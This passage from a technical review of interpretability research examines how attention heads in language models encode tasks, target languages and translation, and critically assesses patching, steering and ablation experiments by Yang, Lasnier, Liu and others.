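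So the narrowing must happen some other way. The task signal might make a head that copies capitals attend more to "Japan" and a head that copies clothing attend less. Or facts about Japan may already have reached the last position, where later heads and perceptrons select the capital. Comparing the answer heads' attention weights before and after the patch would distinguish these explanations.

The inserted vectors could also raise accuracy in two ways that bypass the answer heads. They may favour city names directly, since words such as "city" and "Tokyo" can have partly similar unembedding vectors, or perceptrons may respond to them. To measure how much of the effect passes through the answer heads, one would insert the lexical task heads' outputs while holding the answer heads' outputs at their original values. If accuracy fell back to its level before the patch, the route through the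 answer heads would account for the gain. Layer order provides an easier check, because a lexical task head in layer 29 can't influence an answer head in layer 20.

### When the examples suggest another task

A failed prompt may also contain a strong signal for the wrong task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the producer. But North Korea is both the producer and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile, and the model answers "America" instead of "Dodge".

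Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing this misleading pair with control prompts that had the same number of examples and the same products as queries, but used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts tended to activate fewer producer heads, and less strongly, but they activated the country heads more strongly.

The pattern fits the account of two competing tasks, but the country heads might respond simply because the prompt contains a country name. Showing that they cause the wrong answer would require turning them down on the ambiguous prompts and checking whether the model goes back to answering "Dodge". An easier test is to add a country name unrelated to the answers, for instance by including a product called "Air India" in an otherwise clear list. If the country heads become just as active but the model still names producers, their activity alone doesn't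 explain the errors.

The second ambiguity test uses lists of two numbers, and the intended rule is to choose the even one.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Query | Even number | First number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | [2, 5] → 2 | [3, 4] → 4 | [1, 6] | 6 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | [2, 5] → 2 | [4, 3] → 4 | [1, 6] | 6 | 1 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the even number on 94% of the control prompts and on none of the ambiguous ones. In the paper's sample ambiguous prompt, the query is [6, 1], for which both rules give 6. The score of 0% therefore suggests that the scored lists put the odd number first, as in [1, 6]. Calling the result a failure is also a little harsh, since both rules fit the ambiguous examples equally well.

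The control has a bigger problem, which is that a model could pass it without any notion of evenness. The answer in its second example is the second number in the list, and so is the correct answer for [1, 6]. A model that just repeated the position of the latest answer would score 100% on prompts like this and 0% on the ambiguous ones. Asking about [6, 1] after the control examples would show whether the model does this, because the even rule gives 6 and copying the position gives 1.

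### Does "pair" mean "even"?

The decoded words "pair", "two" and "duo" could still refer to either the even-number rule or the two-number format. Head (L18, H8) suggests they refer to the format. On the number lists, it decodes to "pairs", "duo" and "couple", but on "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:", it decodes to "trio", "dozen" and "multiple". The head seems to encode a quantity of things, which is two in each number list.

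The ambiguity experiment provides some evidence the other way. Ambiguous prompts also contain two-number lists, so heads that name only the format should be just as active there. Yang and colleagues report that fewer even-rule heads and more first-number heads are active on the ambiguous prompts. But this could happen without any signal for evenness, because words such as "first" and "beginning" may push "pair" out of a head's top ten tokens when the examples favour the first number.

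Longer lists would help show whether the heads encode the task or the format of the list. In examples such as [2, 5, 7] → 2 and [3, 9, 4] → 4, the rule is still to choose the even number, but each list has three items. If the logit lens then shows "trio" instead of "pair", the heads were encoding the format.

### What scaling can show

Multiplying a head's average by $s=1$ tests whether its normal contribution is enough to produce the answer. A larger factor tests whether the same direction would work if it were stronger. Suppose the model needs a task signal of strength 10, of which the lexical task heads normally supply 4 and other heads supply 6. On "Japan:" the other heads supply nothing, so the patch begins to work at $s=2.5$. The lexical task heads are then part of the mechanism, but they normally supply only part of the signal it needs. If strengths simply add up, as they do in this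 example, the smallest factor that works gives a rough estimate of the heads' share, which here is 1/2.5, or 40%.

Real models aren't linear, so a vector several times its usual size may have effects that it never has in normal use. In one code-generation example, the model kept writing JavaScript at a factor of $s=1$, switched to Python at $s=6$, and just repeated the word "Python" at $s=10$. The most informative figures are therefore the accuracy at $s=1$ and the range of factors over which the intervention works.

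Scaling a head's average output to the norm of a typical output can also make the task signal stronger than it is on real prompts. For example, if every output has a task part of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 4 that depends on the country, each output has length 5. The country parts largely cancel in the average, so its length is about 3. Scaling the average by 5/3 restores the usual length but makes the task part about 1.7 times as strong as on any real prompt.

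### Random heads and ablation

Yang and colleagues describe no control with random heads. Their currency control changes the heads' outputs but uses the same heads, so it doesn't test whether heads that name the task work better than others. To test that, one would take an equal number of random heads that fail the word-list rule, from the same layers, average their outputs on the same capital-city prompts, scale them to equal norm and insert them into "Japan:". If these heads recovered 10% of the performance and the lexical task heads 60%, the decoded words would have been a good guide to which heads carry the task. If they recovered 50%, the task signal would be spread across many heads, and selecting by words would make little difference.

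The second outcome is plausible. Pham and colleagues chose 20 heads with each of two methods. One used the causal ranking from function vectors, and the other traced the model's answer back through the network to the words in the instruction that define the task. The two sets were mostly different, but both could steer the models. Accuracy with the traced heads was up to 19.4 percentage points higher when one set served all tasks, but the methods did about equally well when they chose a separate set for each task. A successful insertion therefore doesn't show that the inserted heads are the only ones carrying the task, or even the main ones.

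Another control uses a random vector of the same size to test whether any sufficiently large change would have the same effect. Cheng and Zhang included this control when they replaced whole residual-stream vectors at the examples of one task with averages from another. For their most successful pair of tasks, 95% of the outputs switched to the other task. None switched when they used noise of the same magnitude or vectors from random sources. When they inserted the correct vectors at shuffled positions, 55% switched, although the text of the paper gives 0% for all three controls. The results come from only 20 prompts, but the gap between 95% and 0% is far too large to be chance.

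Even with good controls, insertion shows only that the heads' outputs can help, not that the model needs them on an ordinary prompt. Testing that requires ablating the heads on prompts the model answers correctly, and Yang and colleagues don't report doing this. If removing the capital-city heads reduced accuracy on "The capital city of Japan is" from 95% to 40%, while removing equally many random heads reduced it to 90%, the model would clearly depend on them. Repeating the test with examples in place of the instruction would show whether it depends on them with both styles of prompt.

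The average that replaces a head's output has to come from prompts of many unrelated tasks, so that it reflects the head's usual output without information about capitals. An average over capital-city prompts would still contain "cities" and would remove very little of the task.

Inserting a vector and adding noise can support opposite conclusions about the same position. Cheng and Zhang added noise to the first token of the query in Llama-3.2-3B and reduced accuracy by 53 to 100% in layers 0 to 14, but inserting another task's vector at that token never made the model switch tasks. They conclude that the position is necessary but not sufficient for the task. However, the first query token is part of the word the model has to process, so noise there destroys the input as well as any task information. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the position held information about the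 task.

### Where the task sits along the prompt

Yang and colleagues read and patch the heads only at the last token. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give good reason for this choice on simple tasks. They gave Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters a series of question-and-answer examples, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. They saved the residual-stream vector at different tokens and inserted each vector at the matching token of a prompt without examples, as Hendel and colleagues had done at the last token.

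On most tasks, only the vector from the colon after "A" let the model perform the task. Vectors from the "Q", its colon, the line break and the "A" itself gave accuracy close to zero in most cases. Yet at all of these tokens, classifiers could identify almost perfectly which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained. So the model keeps information that distinguishes the tasks throughout the prompt, but the form that can direct an answer appears mostly just before the answer. Inserted vectors also worked better when they came from later in the prompt, after more examples.

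Cheng and Zhang seem to find the opposite, since patching a single position did not transfer a task at any of the 28 layers in their experiments. But they patched the last token of the examples and the first token of the query, not the final token of the prompt, which is the position that worked for Li and colleagues. The inserted vector also had to override five examples of another task in their prompts, whereas a bare prompt has no competing examples.

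Replacing the vectors at all the example answers at once worked for some tasks. In layer 8, this made the model switch from repeating a word to writing it in capitals on 94% of 50 prompts. Replacing only the vectors at the example inputs had no effect. But across all 56 pairs of tasks, the average success rate was 16.7%, and 40 pairs stayed below 10%. The successful pairs had answers of a similar form, and adding a full stop to the capitalised word prevented the transfer between two versions of the same task. The vectors may have carried something closer to an answer format than to a task. The effect had nearly disappeared by layer 16, which suggests that the model no longer relied on the example positions by then.

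The two sets of results are consistent if the model's early layers infer the task at the example answers and later layers move this information to the last token. Applying the logit lens at the last token would then find the heads that move the information but miss the heads that infer the task.

Some tasks don't fit into one vector at one token. Li and colleagues found that two counting tasks, one for colours and one for fruit, transferred poorly. Even with 32 examples in the source prompt, the inserted vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached when the examples were in its prompt. *Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?* (2026), a replication on smaller Gemma 3 models, reports 74 to 115% recovery on language tasks and 15 to 28% on algorithmic ones. When Li and colleagues asked for several tasks in a row, such as an antonym followed by a translation,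 the vector at the colon covered only the first. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers. A researcher who decodes heads only at the end of such a prompt would find the first task and might conclude that the model had no representation of the others.

### Reliability across models

An intervention that works in one model may fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy with five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the inserted vector reached a given fraction of that accuracy.

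| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues searched over the layer, the number of heads and a multiplier between 0.5 and 64, and reported the maximum, so the results in the second and third rows are optimistic. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations in the second row never reached half of the normal accuracy. The best multiplier differed between models, so scaling is commonly needed, and not only for lexical task heads.

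Yang and colleagues ran their causal experiments on eight models, all from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The effect therefore isn't an accident of one model, but the failures in the table are a reason not to assume it elsewhere. Their method avoids one weakness of function vectors because it doesn't fix the number of heads in advance. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors for capitals had no effect until they included 128 heads, and kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. For translation from English into other languages, function vectors built from 2 to 32 heads did worse than those built from 64 or 128, whereas a small number of heads was usually enough for translation into English.

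## Finding heads that carry a language

Translation seems well suited to selecting heads by name, because most target languages have a one-word name and a model writing French needs some internal signal for French whatever the sentence is about. But "French" is also a nationality, so a head whose output decodes to "French" may carry either meaning. A head can also carry the language without naming it, for example by raising the scores of common French words such as "le" and "pour". Some researchers therefore look for the names first and then intervene on the heads, while others find heads by intervention and decode their outputs afterwards.

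### Language or nationality?

For translation, the word lists of Yang and colleagues contain only names of the target language, not "translate". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same few heads appear for more than one language. The table shows the prompt styles for which the paper reports each head.

| Head | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L14, H24) | both | both | not shown |
| (L24, H3) | both | both | both |
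| (L27, H20) | instruction | both | instruction |
| (L31, H7) | examples | examples | both |
| (L17, H23) | instruction | examples | both |

The paper prints only about five heads per prompt, so we can conclude little from "not shown". Of the printed heads, (L24, H3) is the most consistent, naming both the language and the country for all three targets.

The country names make these results harder to interpret. If (L24, H3) carried only the language, "France" would rank so high only because its unembedding vector is similar to that of "French". Other heads produce tokens less closely tied to language. The top token of (L31, H7) is "Hamburg" on the German examples and "Buenos", presumably the start of "Buenos Aires", on the Spanish ones. On the instruction-based German prompt, (L19, H25) decodes to "GmbH", the German term for a limited company, and "hausen", a common ending of German place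 names. These tokens are related to Germany, but they don't suggest translation.

Head (L17, H15) is probably about places. It yields "France" and "Paris" on the French examples, and "country" on questions about a landmark's location. None of its printed tokens are on the French list, so the rule would correctly exclude it on this prompt.

Head (L17, H23) is harder to classify. On the French instruction it gives five forms of "French" in three languages, and on the Spanish one it gives "Spanish" along with "untranslated", "translated" and "translator". These outputs are consistent with a translation head, but on the German examples it gives "Swiss" and "European". It also gives "Alps", "Austria", "Austrian" and "Vienna" on a list of musicians and their instruments that ends with the Austrian pianist Friedrich Gulda and involves no translation. The head may carry a broad cultural origin, such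 as the target language in a translation prompt or the country associated with a musician's name.

It is hard to tell whether a head that writes "French" carries a language or a nationality, because English uses the same word for both. Hindi, Swahili and Latin would be better targets because their names don't double as nationalities. A head that writes "Hindi" rather than "Indian" carries a language rather than something closer to a nationality. One could also test French with a prompt that isn't about translation. If (L24, H3) writes "French" as strongly on "The nationality of Claude Debussy is" as on a translation prompt, its output doesn't depend on translation.

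Inserting the head's average output on French translation prompts into a different prompt would show how later layers use the signal. The new prompt could ask about a capital city without naming the country. If the model answers "Paris", the vector specifies the country there, even if it also turns "dog" into "chien" in a translation prompt. A single "French" vector might serve for both language and nationality, with the rest of the prompt determining which one matters, as it does for the English word "French".

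### Python and JavaScript

Programming language names don't also refer to nationalities, so they avoid that problem. Yang and colleagues looked for heads that name Python or JavaScript on HumanEval-X, a set of 164 programming problems with versions in several languages. The word lists again contain only spellings of the language names.

| Head | Language of the problem | Some of the decoded tokens |
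|---|---|---|
| (L09, H13) | Python | Python, PYTHON, python |
| (L24, H26) | Python | pytest, .py, PYTHON |
| (L27, H28) | Python | Python, 编程 ("programming") |
| (L09, H13) | JavaScript | Javascript, javascript, code |
| (L14, H07) | JavaScript | JavaScript, [js, javascript |
| (L23, H10) | JavaScript | JavaScript, 编程 ("programming") |

Each sample problem in the paper gives the first line of a function's code and a comment describing what the function does. Neither language's name appears in the problems, so a head can't produce "JavaScript" by copying it. The model must have inferred the language from syntax such as `const` and `=>`. This makes the code prompts better evidence than "The French translation of dependent is", which names the language. Head (L09, H13) names whichever language the problem uses, much as (L24, H3) does for human languages.

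To test whether these heads affect the output, Yang and colleagues amplified the Python heads on JavaScript problems. With a moderate scaling factor, the model produced Python 90% of the time.

In the printed example for the moderate factor of 6, however, the model writes `// Python` and then a correct Python loop, with every line behind the two slashes that mark a comment in JavaScript. In the reverse experiment, the model writes JavaScript behind the `#` that marks a comment in Python. In both cases the new language appears inside comments of the old one, so a computer running the file would ignore it. If the 90% includes completions like these, the heads have less control over the output language than a reader would infer from that figure.

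Another problem is that the word "Python" appears at the top of the output. The inserted vectors decode to "Python", so multiplying them by 6 makes the model more likely to write that word. Once the word is in the text, any model would continue in Python. In that case, the heads would have caused the switch through one visible word, rather than by carrying the language through the rest of the program. To test this, one could prevent the model from outputting any spelling of "Python" and see whether it still changes language.

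### Corrupting the language or the meaning

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite order, choosing heads by patching and decoding them only at the end. They split translation into two requirements, writing in the target language and preserving the source's meaning, and looked for the heads responsible for each.

A clean prompt has five English sentences with their French translations, say, followed by a sixth English sentence. It gives no instruction and doesn't name either language. Each clean prompt has two corrupted versions:

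- For language, each French translation gives way to a correct translation into some other language, such as Spanish, Japanese or Arabic. The examples still show translation, but no longer into French.
- For meaning, each French translation gives way to a random French sentence. The examples still show that answers are in French, but not that they have anything to do with the question.

The researchers then run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde c$ and replace the output of one head $l$ with its average over clean prompts. Let $p(y\mid\tilde c)$ be the probability of the correct next token $y$ before the replacement, and $p_l(y\mid\tilde c)$ its probability afterwards. The head's score is the change in log-probability:

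$$\Delta_l=\log\frac{p_l(y\mid\tilde c)}{p(y\mid\tilde c)}$$

If the replacement raises the probability of the right French word from 5% to 20%, the score is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. The heads that score highest under the first corruption are the language heads, and those that score highest under the second are the translation heads. Todd and colleagues scored function-vector heads similarly, but used the plain difference in probability. A rise from 0.1% to 1% increases the logarithmic score more than a rise from 30% to 60%.

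A full sentence adds a complication that single words don't have, because it isn't obvious which of its tokens to test. If the translation starts with "Paris est", the word "Paris" says nothing about the language, since Spanish and German would start with it too. "Est" does. Lasnier and colleagues therefore give the model the correct translation up to each position in turn, and pick the position $i^*$ at which the clean and corrupted prompts lead to the most different predictions:

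$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid c,y_{<i})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\tilde c,y_{<i})\big)$$

For the language corruption, this position is likely to be early, because after a few words of correct French, even the corrupted prompt makes it clear that the answer is in French. That may be why simply testing the first token worked about as well in most cases. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it gave the same top two language heads for French, (L24, H0) and (L17, H7). In smaller models, the choice of position mattered more for how well the heads could later steer the model.

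### How separate the two sets are

Lasnier and colleagues used 11 base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The sentences came from FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in over 200 languages. The 20 translation directions were to and from English for Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. The fullest results are for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where only five to ten heads stood out for each demand. These were largely the same heads in every direction, and a single worked example in the prompt was enough to find them.

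To compare the two sets, the researchers took the top 5% of heads from each ranking and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.13. For two sets of equal size, this means that each shares a fraction

$$\frac{2J}{1+J}=\frac{0.26}{1.13}\approx 23\%$$

of its heads with the other. Lasnier and colleagues call the sets mostly disjoint, which is fair, since 77% of each isn't in the other. But two random sets of this size would share only 5%. A head that matters for the language is thus over four times as likely as a random head to matter for the meaning as well.

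The top 5% is also a generous cut-off. Fewer than ten heads clearly stand out, so most of the heads in each set must have small scores, and their order may be partly noise. An index for the top 1%, which the researchers later use for steering, would be more informative.

Comparing the heads' output vectors gives clearer evidence that they do different jobs. The top language head's average outputs for two translation directions were similar mainly when the target language was the same. Otherwise, they were no more similar to each other than to the head's output on ordinary web text, except for related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese or Japanese and Chinese. The top translation head's output varied little between languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 for most pairs of directions and near zero with its output on web text. Similarities were lower for Wolof in both heads, probably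 because the model has learned little of the language.

### Steering without an instruction

Lasnier and colleagues then gave the 12-billion-parameter model a prompt containing only "Q:", an English sentence, and "A:". At every token the model generated, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of translation heads. The model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Its average BLEU score was 34.9, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. With five examples in the prompt and no steering, the average was 37.5.

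The vectors worked at their natural size, so the objection to large scaling factors doesn't apply here. In tests on three models, the best factors were between 0.5 and 3, and using fewer heads required a larger factor. The researchers could also combine the language vectors for one target language with translation vectors from another language pair and lose little quality, unless that pair included Wolof.

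Steering with only one group of heads gave poor scores. The paper illustrates the errors with five English sentences for which French was the target.

| Subject of the sentence | Translation heads only | Language heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Naval blockade of Germany | French translation | "Vrai" ("true") |
| Chinese emissions target | Chinese translation | French translation |
| Size of China's cuts | Chinese translation | French translation |
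| Epidemic in India | Spanish translation | French translation |
| Career of a *Simpsons* writer | French translation | "Vrai" |

With only the translation heads, the model keeps the meaning but not the language. The two sentences about China come out in Chinese, which suggests that a sentence's topic can determine the output language when nothing else does. None of the five outputs is a copy of the English, although a copy would preserve the meaning perfectly. So these heads seem to carry something like "the same thing in another language" rather than just "the same meaning".

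The last column doesn't fit neatly with the proposed division of labour, because three of the five outputs are good French translations made without the translation heads. An English sentence and a push towards French may often be enough for a model to infer that the task is translation. The language heads could also carry some of the signal to translate, which would fit the 23% overlap. Five selected examples are too few to settle this, but the average scores show that translation is worse without the second group.

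### Into English and out of English

Steering shows what the heads can do, but not whether the model needs them. To test that, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model an ordinary translation instruction and set the outputs of selected heads to zero. They compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random heads. The result depends on the translation direction.

| Heads removed | From English | Into English |
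|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model loses the target language | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality declines gradually | Quality collapses, but the output stays in English |

Removing 1% of the language heads was enough to cause the collapse in the first column. The model switched languages mid-sentence. For example, one French translation of a statement about emissions begins correctly, uses the Spanish for "carbon dioxide", and then repeats the rest of the English source.

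Lasnier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the models' mainly English training data, which makes English the default output, so the models need the language heads to write French but not to write English. Their patching scores fit this explanation, since language heads had smaller effects when English was the target. Models may still have an internal signal for English, even if they don't need it to write English. Hendel and colleagues found "English" among the top decoded tokens of a French-to-English task vector.

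If removing a head that decodes to "English" changes nothing, the head might still carry the target language, because the model defaults to English without it. A fairer test would make the head's signal compete with another language, for instance by giving the model French examples, inserting the "English" head's output, and checking whether the model switches to English.

Two problems could distort the ablation results. Setting a head to zero removes everything it writes, and the selected heads may write longer vectors than random ones, so part of the extra damage could come from the size of the change. Also, with the translation heads removed, one printed output matches the reference translation exactly, including French quotation marks and the title "M." before the speaker's name, which the English lacks, so the model may well have been trained on this translation. If it was, the scores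 understate how much the model depends on the translation heads, because it can reproduce some translations from memory.

### Names, places and ordinary words

Lasnier and colleagues decoded the heads only after these steps. For each of five directions, they took the top language head, averaged its output over the clean prompts and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Here are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, including whether any of the top ten tokens would match a list of the language's names like the ones Yang and colleagues used.

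| Target | Some of the highest tokens | Match with a list of names |
|---|---|---|
| French | French, à, pour, dé, Quebec | yes |
| Portuguese | Brazilian, Portuguese, Brazil, Portugal | yes |
| Swahili | Tanzania, African, Africa, Kenya, Kenyan | no |
| Chinese | punctuation, 其他 ("other"), 可以 ("can") | no |
| Arabic | short words such as "with" and "in", single letters | no |

A search by name would thus have found the head for two of the five languages, even though the patching experiment ranked it first for all five. (These may not all be the same head, because each direction has its own ranking.)

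The tokens give mixed evidence on whether such heads encode a language or a place. Eleven of the 20 Swahili tokens name Africa, its countries or its peoples. "Swahili" isn't on the list, possibly because it isn't a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. But the countries include Nigeria, which is across the continent from where people speak Swahili. The Portuguese tokens include "Chilean", the beginning of "Uruguay", and "soccer". Chileans and Uruguayans speak Spanish, so the list looks like a set of associations with Brazil and its neighbours. The French list fits a language better, since "Quebec" and "Québec" both rank above "France", and Quebec shares France's language but not its nationality.

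Adding place names to the list would catch the Swahili head. But it would also catch heads that carry the topic of a sentence, such as one that writes "Kenya" when the source text is about Nairobi. To tell the two kinds apart, one could translate sentences about Norway or Peru into Swahili and see which heads still write "Kenya".

For Chinese and Arabic, longer lists of names wouldn't help, because the head decodes to ordinary words and characters of the language. Even for French, only five of the 20 tokens are names of the language or of places. The other 15 are words such as "pour", "le" and "en", or accented fragments such as "dé" and "és".

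The names are also specific to one model size. The table lists the first few tokens for the same three languages in three Gemma 3 models.

| Parameters | French | Portuguese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | à, la, que, tout | uma, não, mais, você | kwa, kwenye, katika, una |
| 4 billion | French, à, pour, dé | Brazilian, Portuguese, Brazil | Tanzania, African, Africa |
| 12 billion | RÉ, é, ÈRE, équ | mesmo, pessoas, mencion | とれ, semasa, pemer, ご |

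In the 1-billion model, the top language heads decode mostly to words of the target language, and the only name of a language, place or people in the three lists is "Kenyans", in the Swahili list. The 12-billion model's three lists contain no names of languages or places. Its Swahili list is mostly Malay, Indonesian or Japanese, and "kuwa" ("to be") is the only clearly Swahili word in it. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, gives programming terms and fragments for every language. If these models are typical, language heads don't usually name the language, and the 4-billion model's heads are unusually easy to read.

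This seems to conflict with the finding that heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produce "French", "German" and "Spanish" across many prompts. But Yang and colleagues selected their heads for producing names, so they would have found such heads even if they were rare. Their experiment also differs in using an instruction-tuned model and single words, and in decoding each prompt separately. Running both selection methods on one model with the same prompts would show how many of the heads with the largest effect also produce names.

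### Is "le" a signal or an answer?

If language heads write common words of the language, one could select them with a different kind of list. For French, the list would hold the few hundred most frequent words, minus those equally common in other languages, and each head would be scored by how many of its top tokens are on it. Removing shared words matters because "la", "que" and "de" are common in both French and Spanish, and Japanese shares many characters with Chinese.

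Such a list creates a new ambiguity, because "le" may also be the word the model is about to write. An answer head just supplies the correct next French word, such as "maison" in one sentence and "le" in another. When we average its output over many sentences, the rare words cancel out, and the average decodes to the most frequent French words. A head that just signals "write French" would give the same list. Lasnier and colleagues decoded averages, so we can't tell from their lists which kind of head they found.

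Decoding single prompts would help distinguish heads that signal the language from heads that supply the answer. On a sentence whose next French word is "maison", an answer head should put "maison" near the top, while a language head should give "le", "pour" and "des" as usual. The interventions already suggest to some extent that the heads signal the language. The averages contain no particular answer, but they push the model into French. When the researchers removed the language heads, the model often kept the meaning and changed language, which would be unexpected if those heads supplied the answers.

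Lexical task heads are harder to tell apart from answer heads in translation than in questions about capital cities. If the question asks for the capital of Japan, "city" describes the answer but is never the answer itself. In a translation into French, "le" can be both a sign that the text is French and a correct part of it.

### Translation heads decode to fragments

The translation heads give the least readable output. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the top tokens for English to French include "í", "ś", "Pérez", "Pokémon" and "ización". In the 12-billion model, they include "Vegetation", "Planting", "Cryptocurrency" and "Party". Searching the top tokens for words about translation or meaning would not find these heads, even though removing them ruins translation into English.

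The token lists for different directions are similar. In the 4-billion model, the French and Portuguese lists share at least ten tokens, including "Pérez" and "Pokémon", and in the 12-billion model, "Vegetation" appears in the lists for all five directions. Vectors that point nearly the same way should produce similar lists, so this overlap is consistent with the high cosine similarities but adds no information about what the vectors mean.

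The mixture of scripts, which includes Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian, is weak evidence that these heads carry meaning independently of language, though Lasnier and colleagues take it as further support for that idea. A vocabulary that covers many languages will give a jumble of scripts for almost any vector that the lens can't decode meaningfully, and some of Yang and colleagues' early heads give similar jumbles on translation prompts. It would take a few minutes to check whether heads with no effect on translation decode to equally mixed lists. If they do, the mixture has no special connection with meaning.

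Yang and colleagues' lists contain only the target language, so they couldn't have identified a head that carries the demand to translate, even if its output were readable. The closest candidate in their printed output is head (L17, H23), which writes "translated" and "translator". It counts as a lexical task head because it also writes "Spanish". If it carries the demand to translate, it should write "translated" for every target language, and adding its output to a bare English sentence should make the model translate the sentence into some language. The French and German prompts are slight evidence against this, since none of the tokens printed for them has to do with translation.

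### Heads that other tests pick out

Which heads researchers find for translation depends partly on what they corrupt in the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues compared their results with two earlier studies of English-to-Chinese translation in Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues had patched heads on single-word translation. Four of their top five count as language heads under the new method, but their most important head, (L31, H8), had almost no effect. They had altered the instruction in the prompt, and Lasnier and colleagues' prompts contain no instruction, so this head may pick up the language from an instruction. Wang and colleagues had patched heads on whole sentences, and three of their top five are among the new top five translation heads. Earlier researchers may therefore have treated a mixture of language heads and translation heads as a single set of translation components.

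A different approach leaves translation out altogether. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for heads that matter when a model reads ordinary text in a given language. They attach an adjustable multiplier $m_i$ to each head and measure how the model's prediction error, or loss $\mathcal L$, responds to it on Wikipedia articles in language $c$:

$$\text{score}_c(i)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal X_c}\left[\left|m_i\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial m_i}\right|\cdot\mathbb 1\!\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x)}{\partial m_i}<0\right)\right]$$

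Switching a head off lowers its multiplier from 1 to 0, which changes the loss by roughly $-\partial\mathcal L/\partial m_i$. The loss should therefore rise when the derivative is negative, and the formula counts only the texts where it is. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads at once, whereas switching the heads off one by one would take 1,024 runs in an 8-billion-parameter model.

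For each language, Liu and colleagues switched off the top 2% of heads, excluding those that mattered for every language. The table gives the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, for two languages in each of their three models.

| Model | Language | All heads on | Random heads off | The language's own heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
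| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Vietnamese | 5.14 | 5.20 | 8.91 |

The effect is fairly specific, because for nearly every language, removing its own heads raised perplexity the most. English was affected least in all three models, with perplexity rising by 13 to 20%, compared with 21 to 117% for the other languages. As with the asymmetry in translation, the cause may be that most of the training text is English. English processing might be spread over more heads, or depend more on the shared heads that Liu and colleagues left out.

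These language heads probably do a different job from those of Lasnier and colleagues. In the middle of a Chinese article, the model has to combine characters into words and handle Chinese grammar, and a head that helps with this would score highly. It hardly needs a signal to continue in Chinese. The heads' location fits this explanation, as they are mostly in the lower layers, whereas the heads that write "French" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are mostly in layers 14 to 31. But the two jobs may not be entirely separate, since Liu and colleagues found that weakening the English heads made models that had slipped into English return to the language of the input when summarising news articles.

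The slower method is to switch heads off one at a time. Naufil (2026) did this in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* for the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of a compressed version of Aya-23-8B. With each head off, the model answered 500 questions about passages in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Some heads affected only the English score, some only the Hindi score, and others both or neither.

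With so many heads, some of these patterns would arise by chance. Suppose that removing any head changes 16 of the 500 verdicts, each equally likely to become right or wrong. The net change then has a standard deviation of four questions, and one or two of the 384 heads will gain or lose at least 12 questions, or 2.4 percentage points, by chance. Such a head would look specific to English if its Hindi score stayed level. In one of Naufil's examples, removing any of eight different heads changed the answer from "insoluble" to "soluble" uranium compounds. It seems more likely that the model was nearly undecided on that question than that all eight heads have a special role in English. Repeating the test on a second set of 500 questions would show which heads keep their pattern.

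Neither Liu and colleagues' score nor Naufil's uses decoded words, so a head can rank highly on either without naming a language. The plain logit lens would be a poor way to check whether heads in the lower layers name one, because it works badly there. It is more promising for the late layers of Aya-23-8B. One could decode each of Naufil's 384 heads on the same passages and check whether the heads that matter only for Hindi produce "Hindi", "India", or common Hindi words.

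## Scoring heads by labels, concepts or answers

Researchers can't use a list of task names to find a head that writes the possible answers to a task instead of its name. They can still use the unembedding matrix to compare the head's output with any tokens, and measure how well the two match instead of counting words in a top ten. Four studies do this with different targets: the labels of a classification task, the words for a concept such as colour, the correct answer, and pairs of words such as "France" and "Paris".

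### The labels of a classification task

Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and ends with "I like this movie. Sentiment:". A model can fail here by writing something that isn't a label, or by writing the wrong label. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, look for separate heads that prevent each kind of failure. Task-recognition heads move the residual stream towards the set of labels, and task-learning heads turn it towards the correct one. (Their study is separate from Yang, Li and colleagues' work on lexical task heads.)

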